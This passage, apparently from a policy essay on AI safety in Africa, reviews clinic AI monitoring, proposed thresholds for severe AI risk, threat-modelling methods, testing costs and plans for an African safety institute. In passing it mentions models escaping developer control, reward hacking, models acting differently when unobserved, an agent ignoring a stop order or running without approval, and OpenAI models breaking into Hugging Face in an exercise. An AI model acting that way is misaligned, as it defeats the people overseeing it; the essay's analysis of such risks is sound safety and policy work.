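| A clinician reviews each piece of advice | Often, if the clinician can read it | Rarely, because each clinician sees only a few cases |
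| Clinics report errors to a team that can switch the tool off | Yes, but after the first cases | Yes, while it is still spreading |
| The programme adds clinics in stages | Sometimes | Yes, while few clinics have the tool |
| Developers test models for deception or help with weapons | No | Yes, for those dangers only |

Review by clinicians is the usual safeguard, but the trial gives reason to doubt it. Experts judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged that in 716 cases clinicians were wrong to follow or ignore the advice. Since more than 90% of the alerts were sound, most of those mistakes must have involved ignoring good advice, at least in part. Clinicians who often do that may not reliably notice when an alert is unsafe.

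A trial can also miss rare but serious harms. The investigators linked no deaths or hospital admissions to AI Consult among about 4,700 patients, which is reassuring, but that result is compatible with serious harm to as many as one patient in 1,600. At that rate, about 30 people a day would be seriously harmed across 1,000 clinics that each see 50 patients daily. The true rate may well be zero, but only continued monitoring can show that.

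Rwanda could do the monitoring at its National Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025 and uses AI and real-time data from the health system (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026)). If many patients came back with untreated infections soon after a software update, the centre's staff might notice before any single clinic did. They would also need the authority to turn the tool off, and the clinics would need paper guidelines to fall back on, which would also help during a power cut or a cyberattack.

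None of this would do much about a model that escaped its developer's control abroad. Testing for that danger has to happen mostly where companies build the models, and those tests don't measure how well a model works in Kinyarwanda. As Orembo argues, a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a place where nobody tested it. A health ministry should therefore treat a developer's safety report and a local language test as separate requirements.

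Horizon 1000 could also settle the question that the Kenyan trial left open. Clinics will have to join in stages, and the partners could choose at random which ones go first. With 50 patients a day at each clinic, even 100 clinics would see 100,000 patients in 20 days. Following them up would cost money, and the comparison would need to run longer than that because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The partners would have to decide to do this before the tools reached most of the clinics, while there were still enough clinics without them for a comparison.

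## A proposal to measure severe AI risk against African economies

In a February 2026 paper, Ireri and eight colleagues call for more safety testing designed around African conditions. They use the clinic programme run by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation to show how fast frontier AI is moving into places unlike those where companies test it. They worry less about a single wrong prescription than about a disaster that kills thousands of Africans or cripples a national economy in a way nobody thought to test for.

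### Why a test may not travel

In an AI safety evaluation, testers guess how a model could cause a disaster, build a task that imitates that scenario, and watch what the model does. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, often in many countries at once. The portability problem is that a result from one setting may not hold in another.

Ireri and colleagues describe two mistakes behind it, both identified in earlier research on fairness in machine learning. Testers fall into the "framing trap" when they check a model's answers but ignore the people and equipment around it, and into the "portability trap" when they assume that what works in one society will work in another.

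The same AI mistake might cause a disaster in one country but not in another. Suppose a health ministry uses a model to spot disease outbreaks. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, but only about 1% of the world's health data comes from the continent, so the model may have been trained on little data about the diseases it has to spot. If it misses an outbreak in a rich country, a laboratory or an alert doctor will probably catch it. Where staff are scarce and the power often fails, the outbreak might spread for weeks. Power cuts also stop water pumps and vaccine fridges, so one failure can cause others.

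The UN's scientific panel supports part of this argument. According to Orembo, it warned that AI systems are least predictable in the low-resource settings where much of the Global South's population lives. Wiaterek and colleagues also expect the risks of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa.

But Ireri and colleagues didn't test any models, so they can't say how large the portability problem is. The joint language test in which Kenya took part found only a modest gap between models' safeguards in English and in other languages, and it covered chatbots' answers rather than hospitals or power grids.

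Low adoption also offers some protection, because a country that doesn't use AI to run its grid can't lose power through an AI's mistake. The nine researchers expect adoption to speed up, and cite the African Union's strategy and the clinics. If they are right, it makes sense to start building local tests now, because good ones take time. They accept that nobody can test every combination of model, language and infrastructure, but they want testers to cover more of them, including African ones.

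### Five definitions of a catastrophe

Testers also have to decide how bad an outcome must be before they look for it. Ireri and colleagues count an outcome as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes a loss of 5% of a country's GDP. They also include hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks, though they leave this out of their short definition.

They based the human threshold on recent African disasters. Attackers killed hundreds of civilians in the Ethiopian town of Axum in about 24 hours in November 2020. Boko Haram killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. The crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months, and Burundi's 2015 crisis killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 within a year. Both thresholds are so high that Burundi's crisis would probably meet neither.

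AI companies set a similar threshold for deaths but a much higher one for economic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

Ireri and colleagues attribute the same figures to Anthropic, but they took them from a 2023 policy that the company has since replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no numbers. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". If anything, this strengthens the researchers' complaint, because Kenya's economy could collapse without destabilising any global system.

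California's much lower threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies to harm from a single incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The nine researchers give New York's threshold as 100 people, but legislators have since changed it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figures. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

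| | People killed or badly hurt | Loss | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No figure | No figure | Existential threats, destabilised global systems or similar |
| California | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident of a listed kind |
| New York, from 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident of a listed kind |
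| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP | Sudden, and impossible without frontier AI |

The American laws are more useful to Africans than they look, because New York's definition doesn't require the victims to be New Yorkers. It seems to cover a model that operates in New York and could help someone kill 51 people in Nairobi with a chemical weapon.

But the incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. A model that wrote incitement for a militia, or overlooked an outbreak, would normally do none of these. Ireri and colleagues think testers are missing these kinds of disaster, so African governments that want to improve on the American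 laws should worry more about the list of incidents than about the numbers.

Laws can change what companies measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI keeps a higher threshold in its separate preparedness document. No African country has as much influence over the company as California or Europe, but several acting together might have some.

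### A $200 billion loss in Kenya and Britain

Ireri and colleagues object to the companies' figure because the same loss affects countries very differently. In their hypothetical example, a disaster costs Kenya $200 billion, roughly 150% of its annual GDP of about $130 billion. The loss would use up Kenya's $10 billion of foreign reserves almost at once, might destroy the currency, and would probably lead to an international bailout lasting decades.

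Britain's GDP is about $3.6 trillion, so the same loss would be about 6% of a year's output. Britain has $175 billion in reserves and could borrow the remaining $25 billion, while insurers would pay for a significant part of the damage. Britain would have a terrible year but would probably recover fairly soon.

| | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
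| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | About 24,000% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
| Britain | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 5.6% |

The companies' threshold is therefore close to a 5% rule for an economy the size of Britain's. Under it, a $100 billion loss in Kenya would not count, nor would the destruction of everything in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. The same accident also tends to cost fewer dollars in a poor country, because buildings and wages are cheaper there. A fixed dollar threshold makes poor countries' disasters look small even when just as many people lose their homes.

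In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, a tiny fraction of that country's GDP. If an AI system stole the same amount from São Tomé's government, the country would lose nearly 10% of a year's output. That loss would be large enough to count under the 5% rule, but too small to meet the companies' threshold or California's threshold of $1 billion.

The rule works less well for larger economies, because 5% of GDP exceeds California's $1 billion threshold in any country whose GDP is above $20 billion. Kenya's threshold is $6.5 billion, so a cyberattack that cost Kenyan banks $3 billion could count as a catastrophe under California's law but not under the definition written for Africa.

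Regional disasters can also fall below the threshold. If an attack cost ten economies of Kenya's size 3% of GDP each, they would lose $39 billion in total, but none would reach its own threshold. Measuring the loss against their combined GDP wouldn't help, because it would still be 3%. A government could fix both problems by setting the threshold at 5% of GDP or $1 billion, whichever is lower. Ireri and colleagues call the exact level debatable and expect to adjust it, so they might well accept this change.

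They chose 5% because they think a country could probably recover from such a loss, while a lower figure would include too many ordinary risks. They don't derive the figure from past recoveries. Droughts and falling commodity prices can cost an African country that much, so a finance ministry could check the figure against its country's losses in past bad years.

### What the malaria campaign got wrong

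Ireri and colleagues use three concepts from research on existential risk to explain how a disaster would happen, which a threshold doesn't do. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, and exposure is the contact between the two, including how many people the hazard could reach.

They illustrate the three with the Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated from 1955 to 1969. The campaign relied mainly on spraying the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) explain in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* that its planners assumed they already had all the knowledge they needed. The planners discouraged local changes to the plan and abandoned older measures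 such as draining marshes. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods.

Malaria declined in much of the world, mostly in places that already had good control programmes. In 2021 it was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, but it was not among the top five on any other continent. Ireri and colleagues argue that the hazard was the same everywhere, but African countries were more vulnerable because their health services were weak and had to treat the sick while money went to eradication. African countries were also more exposed, since many people lived in malarial areas without health services. The researchers think the eradication planners concentrated on the hazard and neglected vulnerability and exposure.

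This history is partly wrong, because the campaign never took place in much of Africa. According to *The Global Health System*, it excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Litsios (2015), in *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa*, quotes WHO's regional director for Africa describing the region's "temporary exclusion" from the eradication plans in 1957. Other approaches were available, such as making treatment easy to get and teaching villagers cheap ways to control mosquitoes. Litsios argues that WHO didn't pursue them because nobody encouraged Africans to look beyond the methods planned for other places.

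The true story may be a better warning about AI. In 1955, delegates objected that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and the planners went ahead anyway. Companies that test their models mostly in rich countries and then release them worldwide are in a similar position, now that African researchers have told them about the gap in their testing.

The comparison has limits, because everyone knew that malaria killed people, whereas no African country has yet had an AI disaster on the scale of these thresholds. The campaign also failed in places with plenty of expertise. Sri Lanka was a model for training malaria specialists, but its monitoring system didn't react to four years of clear deterioration before an epidemic in 1968–1969. An African government that tested an AI system once and then relied on the result could make the same mistake, especially because companies keep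 updating their models.

### Without AI, and all at once

To count as a severe AI risk, a disaster must also come suddenly, and frontier AI must have been necessary for it.

The first condition resembles the "but-for" test that courts use to decide who is liable for harm. Ireri and colleagues want to spend scarce money on dangers that AI creates or magnifies. If a drought would have killed the same number of people without AI, better AI testing wouldn't have saved them.

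They describe the condition in two ways that can give different answers. Suppose violence after an election would have killed 800 people over several months, and AI-written incitement tripled the toll to 2,400, taking it past the threshold. The case meets the condition if AI only has to be necessary for crossing the threshold, but not if AI has to be necessary for the violence itself. The first version seems better, because the framework treats AI as amplifying problems that already exist.

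Either version is hard to apply in advance. The organisers of Rwanda's 1994 genocide used radio to incite killing, so an investigator would have to show that a new campaign needed a frontier model rather than a radio station or an older, cheaper model. A test before release should only require showing that the model would make mass killing much easier.

The nine researchers call a harm sudden if it seems to break with what came before. They assume that a society can manage a slow harm and recover from it more easily than a fast one. For example, they would class 1,000 deaths over a decade as a societal impact of AI.

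### Finding the routes to disaster

Threat modelling means working out in advance how something could go wrong and what might prevent it. Ireri and colleagues match several methods to conditions common in Africa.

| Method | What researchers do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Look at what happened in similar past events, then adjust for what is new about AI | Little money |
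| Structured expert elicitation | Ask experts for probabilities, and give more weight to those who did well on test questions | Few technical specialists |
| Scenario planning | Imagine several futures and check whether a policy would work in each | Little money, or few people online |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Trace how people, machines and regulators keep a system under control, and how they could lose it | A weak state |
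| Hybrid threat modelling | Combine methods and include local grievances and armed groups | Armed conflict |

The most practical suggestion is to split expert elicitation between two groups. AI specialists, including foreign ones, would estimate what models will be able to do. African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what might follow in their own countries. Few people know both subjects well, and splitting the work avoids having to find them.

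Scenario planning is useful where most people are offline, because AI can still affect them. A militia could use a model to write hundreds of versions of a false story about a neighbouring ethnic group, then spread them by radio and text message. A test limited to chatbot users would miss everyone else who heard or read the story.

System-theoretic process analysis treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts. For example, an AI agent might switch power lines on and off while an engineer approves each command over the internet. Every part can work as intended until the connection drops. If the agent then carries on without approval, nobody is supervising it, and if it stops, a hospital may lose power. Under the analysis, the designers would have to choose a safe default before installing the agent. The method takes a lot of work and thorough knowledge of the grid, which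 is a drawback because it is meant for states with little capacity.

Ireri and colleagues don't use any of these methods to follow one African case through to thousands of deaths or a 5% loss. They give a government a threshold and several ways to search for dangers, but no estimate of how likely the dangers are. A finance ministry would need at least a rough estimate to compare a testing programme with a malaria programme. Working through a single case in detail would be a good next step and would take fairly little work.

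They also admit that their approach is poor at finding new kinds of harm, because it mostly works backwards from past disasters. An AI system that escaped human control and killed people worldwide would easily pass the death threshold, but researchers could not have predicted it from any past African disaster.

### Misalignment in Lagos and London

Misalignment is when a model doesn't do what people intended. Ireri and colleagues treated it separately because the AI itself is the source of danger. They considered whether Africa might produce its own kind of misalignment and concluded that it probably wouldn't.

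They looked at three places where the problem could begin. The first is optimisation, the repeated adjustment of a model to improve its score. A model can learn to get a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, and it would do this in Lagos for the same reasons as in London. The second is the model's design, which can favour the wrong lesson from training, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin. African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else.

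The third is data, where Africa differs most. African languages, values and living conditions are scarce in the data that companies use for training, so a model used in Africa may face situations that were rare in its training data, which engineers call distributional shift. This can expose a wrong goal that the model already had, as moving the coin did. The researchers therefore expect that using models in Africa will reveal universal failures more often than it creates new ones.

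This seems right, although one step in the argument is weak. They reason that African data is part of a single human distribution because people everywhere share the same basic needs and abilities. That doesn't rule out a failure that occurs only with a combination of language and circumstances found in one country. It would still have a familiar cause, so engineers could probably fix it with familiar methods.

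The joint language test fits this conclusion. Warnings followed by harmful instructions appeared in other languages as well as Kiswahili, so a developer who properly fixed this safeguard failure might protect users in many languages.

African researchers can therefore contribute without developing their own theory of misalignment, by testing models in conditions that foreign companies rarely try. Developers everywhere could use what they find. The same tests can also help with immediate harms, since a test in Kiswahili could show both that a model gives bad medical advice and that it reveals how to make a poison.

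### What the tests would cost

Ireri and colleagues warn that testing the best models carries a "safety tax" that African institutions can hardly afford. They put the price of these models' output at $10 or more per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and estimate that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. But at $10 per million, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like the bill for a year. Longer prompts, several models and repeated attempts would raise the cost, though many universities could afford the basic amount.

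Equipment is more expensive. Used hardware that can run the largest open-weight models costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000, while a mid-sized model needs a computer costing about $4,500 to $9,000. Testers can save money by using a small model for easy tasks and an expensive model only for hard ones. They can also use free software such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute built for running evaluations. Salaries would probably cost more than computing, whether universities or the African institute proposed by Segun and colleagues ran the tests.

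The nine researchers also suggest asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for grants of computing power. That would help, but testers would depend on the companies whose models they were judging, and a company could withdraw its support after an embarrassing result. An African government that pays for at least some of the computing will find it easier to trust the results.

### Slow harms and unfair loans

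The suddenness condition leaves out many of the harms that worry Africans most. Orembo wants unfair credit scoring treated as urgent, but it rarely causes sudden damage on a national scale. Suppose lending software wrongly refused so many small traders that Kenya lost 0.5% of GDP, or about $650 million, every year. After ten years the losses would total the full $6.5 billion without a sudden disaster.

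Requiring a harm to be sudden can give odd results. Malaria kills about 1,600 Africans a day, but it has done so for so long that nobody would call it sudden. An AI harm that grew gradually until it was equally deadly might never meet the condition.

Ireri and colleagues can reply that they are defining one kind of risk, not listing everything that matters. Slow and fast harms need different methods. A regulator can audit a lender's decisions, find a harmful pattern and order changes while the damage is still small, but the release of an engineered pathogen has to be prevented because it can't be undone.

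This is a good reply as long as somebody has the money and authority to audit the lender. Their assumption that slow harms are easier to manage is weaker, because people may not notice a slow harm. A trader who is refused a loan doesn't know how many others the lender has refused. If donors pay only for work on "severe" risks, the definition could itself crowd out some work on other harms, so a government that adopts it should give credit scoring and similar problems a separate budget.

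### Counting deaths in small countries

The economic threshold depends on the size of the country, but the human threshold of 2,000 deaths does not. São Tomé and Príncipe has about 240,000 people, so 2,000 deaths would be one person in 120, and the country might lose a large share of its nurses and teachers. In Nigeria, which has about 230 million people, the same number of deaths would be roughly one person in 115,000.

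The best reply is that a life counts equally everywhere, whereas a dollar matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. A purely proportional rule would also have absurd results, because with a threshold of 5% of the population, an AI disaster could kill 11 million Nigerians without counting as severe.

This objection to the proposal is the easiest to fix, because a government could keep the fixed number and add a proportional one for small countries. One death per 1,000 people would be 240 deaths in São Tomé. The rule about hundreds of deaths within weeks already covers most such cases, so the addition would matter only when deaths were spread over several months.

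### When a country can't recover

Ireri and colleagues write that losses as large as the companies' thresholds would enter "the realm of existential catastrophe" for most African countries. They call a $200 billion loss an existential crisis for Kenya. Such a loss wouldn't be existential in the usual sense, because humanity would survive with its prospects largely intact.

The 2010 earthquake in Haiti is a rough comparison. It did damage worth slightly more than the country's annual output and killed a huge number of people. Haiti has been in crisis for much of the time since, which supports the claim that a poor country may not recover from such a loss for decades. The comparison does not extend to extinction, which would leave nobody to rebuild.

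In the researchers' defence, a state can stop functioning even if its people survive, and "existential" is a fair word for a threat to a state's existence. The researchers may also have chosen the word partly because it gets attention. A Kenyan minister is responsible for Kenya and has good reason to treat its collapse as the worst outcome worth planning for.

Problems arise when someone applies a number calculated for one meaning to the other. Greaves and MacAskill place an enormous value on preventing extinction because they count all the people who might live later. A bankrupt Kenya would still have future generations, so their calculation can't justify spending on a 5% loss. That spending can be justified without it, because $6.5 billion is 1.3 million times the $5,000 it costs to save a life through the best health programmes.

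## The proposed African AI safety institute and the case that the agendas coincide

Ireri and colleagues separated severe AI risks from slower and smaller ones so that testers would know what to look for. Six months earlier, in August 2025, Segun and colleagues had instead put every kind of AI risk into one African safety agenda and proposed an institute to work on all of them. If the same people can reduce both immediate harms and existential risk, African governments have a much easier choice than either side of the dispute suggests.

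### A definition with room for everything

Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of frontier models. They divide these into immediate risks from current uses of AI and remote risks that are long-term and potentially catastrophic. The 25 authors include Abungu and Wiaterek, who have written elsewhere about catastrophic risk, and Alayande, who has written about informal workers. A broad definition probably made it easier for all of them to sign the same document.

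Existential risk gets very little attention after the definition. One heading in the list of dangers mentions loss of control, but the text below it is about military drones, mercenaries, arms trafficking and armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons. These are serious dangers in the Sahel, but in each of them people lose control of AI to other people. The list leaves out biological weapons but includes electronic waste, such as the estimated 15,000 tons that the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana receives.

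Segun and colleagues use the Global Index on Responsible AI to show how little African countries were doing about safety. Its researchers found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%), counting a country if it had even one initiative by a government or a private group. They gathered their evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, before several of the national AI strategies appeared, so the share has probably risen. Segun and six co-authors also work for the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index.

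### The five proposals

Most of the five proposals by Segun and colleagues would clearly do more about immediate harms than about existential risk, though they don't sort the proposals by the danger each would reduce.

| Proposal | What it could do about immediate harms | What it could do about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance based on human rights | Limit surveillance and discrimination, and give victims a remedy | Little, unless African courts can reach foreign developers |
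| An African AI safety institute | Test locally built models and advise regulators | Test frontier models, if it gets access and computing power |
| Public AI literacy | Help people recognise fakes and scams | Produce better-informed voters and officials |
| An early warning system, with tests in over 25 African languages | Detect deepfakes and organised disinformation | Little, unless the tests also cover dangerous requests |
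| A yearly African Union forum | Draft model regulations and bargain jointly with companies | Agree on African positions for international talks |

The forum would have an initial mandate of at least ten years and publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in the rules. The long mandate makes this one of the more practical ideas, because the forum could keep expertise that is lost after a two-day summit.

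The early warning system is more worrying. It would scan social media, radio and messaging services in real time for malicious content, and flag inflammatory stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo. A government could also use it to find criticism. Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, so their proposal on human rights would have to put firm limits on the system. Restricting it to public posts would be a good start.

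### What has been built since

The closest thing to the proposed institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched on 28 September 2025. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) describes a three-year plan for research, training and policy work. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who lead the hub, both co-wrote the agenda. At the launch, Shock said existential risks were important but had taken up much of the world's safety work, while disinformation, surveillance and the effects on jobs in Africa had received far less attention.

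The hub's early work reflects that view. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a major project in which researchers and community organisations are building registers of AI harms to women and girls. The work is valuable, but a university hub can't order a ministry to stop using a harmful system.

The centre also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which fifteen organisations launched in February 2026 to study AI harms and share what they learn. Two months later, in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers told the AU Commission only to "explore the establishment" of an African Centre of Excellence on AI. The proposed centre would do research, coordinate policy, train officials and help bring AI into the union's peace and security work. The ministers didn't mention a safety institute. They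 were more insistent about a fund for AI infrastructure and start-ups, which they told the Commission to set up faster.

They also asked the Commission to speed up its unfinished Common African Position on AI and security. They backed Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, who says that slumber worries him more than AI does, as the AU's champion for AI.

National governments have been more active. Eswatini's standards authority and its partner AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre's laboratory for testing AI systems against local conditions is still only a proposal. Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, calls Rwanda the first African country with an institution devoted to AI, but Ethiopia already had an AI institute, whose director had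 briefed the AU ministers two months earlier. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* that Namibia opened its institute in September. A national AI agency may spend its time promoting the technology rather than testing it, so the number of these bodies is a poor measure of safety.

In *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (B&FT, 1 December 2026), Paulette Watson was still urging African governments and businesses to develop the ability to evaluate AI for themselves.

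### Orembo's case for a regional institute

Orembo gives such an institute a clearer purpose than Segun and colleagues do. Orembo complains that existing safety institutes concentrate on model risk, while many of the harms Africans experience come from deployment. Model risk is danger from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk is danger from how institutions use the system and whom it reaches, as with a digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse or an automated welfare system that offers no appeal.

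This is partly because safety rules written in rich countries assume that other institutions work. If a company there has to publish a report on its system's failures, a journalist can write about them, a regulator can investigate and a victim can sue. Where the regulator has no powers and the courts are slow, a company can publish the same report without consequence. An African government that copies a foreign disclosure rule may therefore get much less protection from it.

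The distinction doesn't fully match the one between immediate harms and existential risk. A model that helps a criminal make a weapon next week poses a model risk, but the harm is immediate. A dictator who used obedient AI to rule forever would be a deployment risk, and that risk could be existential if such a regime spread across the world and permanently ended humanity's prospects. An institute that studied only deployment would therefore still need to consider some very large dangers.

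Orembo proposes a regional institute that works through the African Union, because few countries could build their own. If twenty governments each paid for two specialists, the institute would have a staff of forty. Wiaterek and colleagues had earlier suggested that the Africa AI Council, which the 40-country alliance Smart Africa initiated, set up a permanent task force on AI safety and security. A task force would probably be quicker to start, but it would do less testing of its own.

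Pooling specialists has a drawback that Orembo doesn't discuss. An AU institute would answer to governments, which are often the source of deployment risk. Its staff might find it awkward to criticise the Ugandan police for using facial recognition cameras while Uganda helped pay the institute's salaries. Orembo wants the institute to include civil society groups because they often see harms first. Including them would help, but a rule that lets staff publish without any member state's consent would help more.

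### Damaged institutions

There are four main reasons to think that work on immediate harms and work on existential risk coincide. Present harms may weaken the institutions needed to deal with larger dangers. The same tools may work against both. Both may come partly from the power of a few firms. Current failures may also be evidence about future ones.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI can damage institutions in ways that matter for human survival. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push the two sides to build far worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think the AI of 2022 could already act as a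 risk factor without being as capable as a person.

Disinformation shows how this might work. False stories make voters distrust the press, the courts and one another. Officials then find it harder to hold powerful people to account, and a ruler or company gains so much power that no one can stop it from taking reckless risks with a dangerous technology.

Each step is plausible. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the idea as a hypothesis and set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so their paper can't show whether AI raises or lowers that risk overall.

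The last step of the argument is the weak one for most African countries. If AI disinformation ruined an election in Malawi, Malawians might suffer for years, but it would barely affect who supervises a laboratory in California. The American and Chinese governments are best placed to prevent loss of control. African governments have excellent reasons to protect their elections, but a slightly lower risk of extinction is a minor one.

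The argument is much stronger when the danger is a disease. Segun and colleagues recall that during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false beliefs led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. That was before current chatbots, which make rumours easier to produce. Suppose someone released an engineered virus, and a vaccine could contain it if 70% of people accepted the injection. A country where 80% of people trusted the health ministry could stop the outbreak. If years of fake recordings had cut that trust to 60%, the virus would keep spreading and neighbouring countries would suffer too, so work against disinformation would also help prevent a catastrophe.

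### Shared tools

An incident register is probably the best example of a tool that serves both agendas. At the February 2026 panel where Thigo spoke, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, said that existing databases of AI incidents cover Africa badly. According to Digital Watch, a search for "Africa" led to material on African Americans. Okolo knew of grading systems at African universities that had caused problems for students. A national register could take reports about those systems and about an AI agent that ignored an order to stop, and the staff taking the reports wouldn't need to know which agenda each one belongs to.

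Purchasing rules can also serve both aims. Thigo suggested that governments include safety benchmarks and audits in their guidelines for buying AI, since companies want African customers. A contract could also require the seller to report security breaches, allow local tests and provide a way to turn the system off. An off switch is useful whether the system is giving wrong doses or sending unauthorised messages. Okolo added that suppliers bombard African governments with AI products that are often unnecessary. Officials who turn down the unnecessary ones save money and avoid the risks of using them.

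Language tests, such as the Kiswahili ones Kenya's team worked on, also serve both aims, using the same translators and much of the same software for each.

The two agendas overlap less as the work becomes more specialised. To find bias in a lending system, an auditor compares decisions about similar applicants, which requires the lender's records. To find deception, a tester has to check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, which takes many trials and perhaps access to the model's inner workings. A lender's software could pass the first test and fail the second. Still, the most convincing of the four arguments for coincidence is that most African governments don't yet have a register, purchasing rules or local tests, so for now they can do a lot of useful work before the two agendas need different specialists.

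### The power of a few firms

Large technology companies can put even rich governments under pressure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $183 billion in a single year, which would have made it the 54th-largest economy if revenue were GDP. Revenue and GDP measure different things, so their Australian example is better evidence. When Australia's government proposed in 2021 that platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The government and the companies eventually reached an agreement, but a smaller country might have given up sooner.

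This imbalance contributes to both kinds of danger. A ministry with little bargaining power has to accept a system it can't inspect, and if a few firms control the best models, outsiders need the firms' consent to check those models for dangerous abilities.

But two problems with the same cause can have conflicting remedies. Open-weight models would make African developers less dependent on foreign firms, and Segun and colleagues say developers can make such models more accurate and less biased by adapting them with local data. They also warn that groups such as Boko Haram could use freely available models for propaganda or to hide from investigators. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons would want companies to keep the most capable models closed, which would leave power with those companies. More competition could also make the companies race harder, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen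 think a race gives developers a reason to neglect safety.

Some demands avoid the conflict. African governments could use the forum Segun and colleagues propose to bargain together for the right to test a model before they buy it. That would give them some power over the companies without giving anyone else a copy of the model.

Many immediate harms would remain even if the firms were weak. Uganda's police, for example, wanted facial recognition cameras and could presumably have bought them from a smaller company.

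### Failures as evidence

A harmful system already in use can show how a more capable one might go wrong. The petitioners in the Kenyan case about Ethiopia allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified posts that led to killings. If they are right, the software held people's attention, roughly as its designers intended, in a place where doing so helped to get people killed. An advanced system with a badly chosen goal could fail in the same way. The case may also show how a company responds when it learns of harm that would cost money to fix, which could be more useful evidence.

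We learn much less from other failures. A model that translates "antibiotics" as "insecticide" fails because its Tigrinya is poor, whereas a model needs more ability to deceive its testers. As companies improve their models, mistranslation should become less of a problem, while deception could become more of one. An institute that tracked only translation errors might report steady progress for years while the models became more dangerous.

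A failure today is useful evidence about better models if its cause will still be present in them. An incident register should therefore record why a system failed as well as whom it hurt. A spelling mistake in Shona is usually not worth reporting to safety researchers abroad, but a system exploiting a loophole in its instructions is, even if the only damage was a few wrongly graded exams.

### Where the work divides

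Some dangers arise inside foreign laboratories before any African customer is involved, and a government's main tool against them is diplomacy. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own exercise, and testing before purchase in Lusaka would not have prevented it. Orembo notes that even the established safety institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with companies to test models early. An African institute would also need the companies' agreement, and it would struggle to run large tests because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

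Work on biological misuse needs different expertise. The people who check a chatbot's Kiswahili are unlikely to know how to secure a laboratory or screen DNA orders. It also needs different publication rules. Testers who find that a model mistranslates a drug's name should tell every clinic at once, but if they find a way to get biological weapons advice out of a model, they should tell the developer and very few others. One institute could do both kinds of work, but only with separate procedures, and foreign partners might not share sensitive findings with an institute that usually publishes what it finds.

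Other harms can't be found by testing a model. Daniel Motaung's allegations against Sama and Meta included irregular pay. A contractor could cheat every worker who labels its data and still deliver good labels, and the model trained on them could pass every safety test. To find wage theft, an inspector has to read payslips and talk to workers. That work is justified even though it does nothing to prevent loss of control.

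### Ten staff, then five

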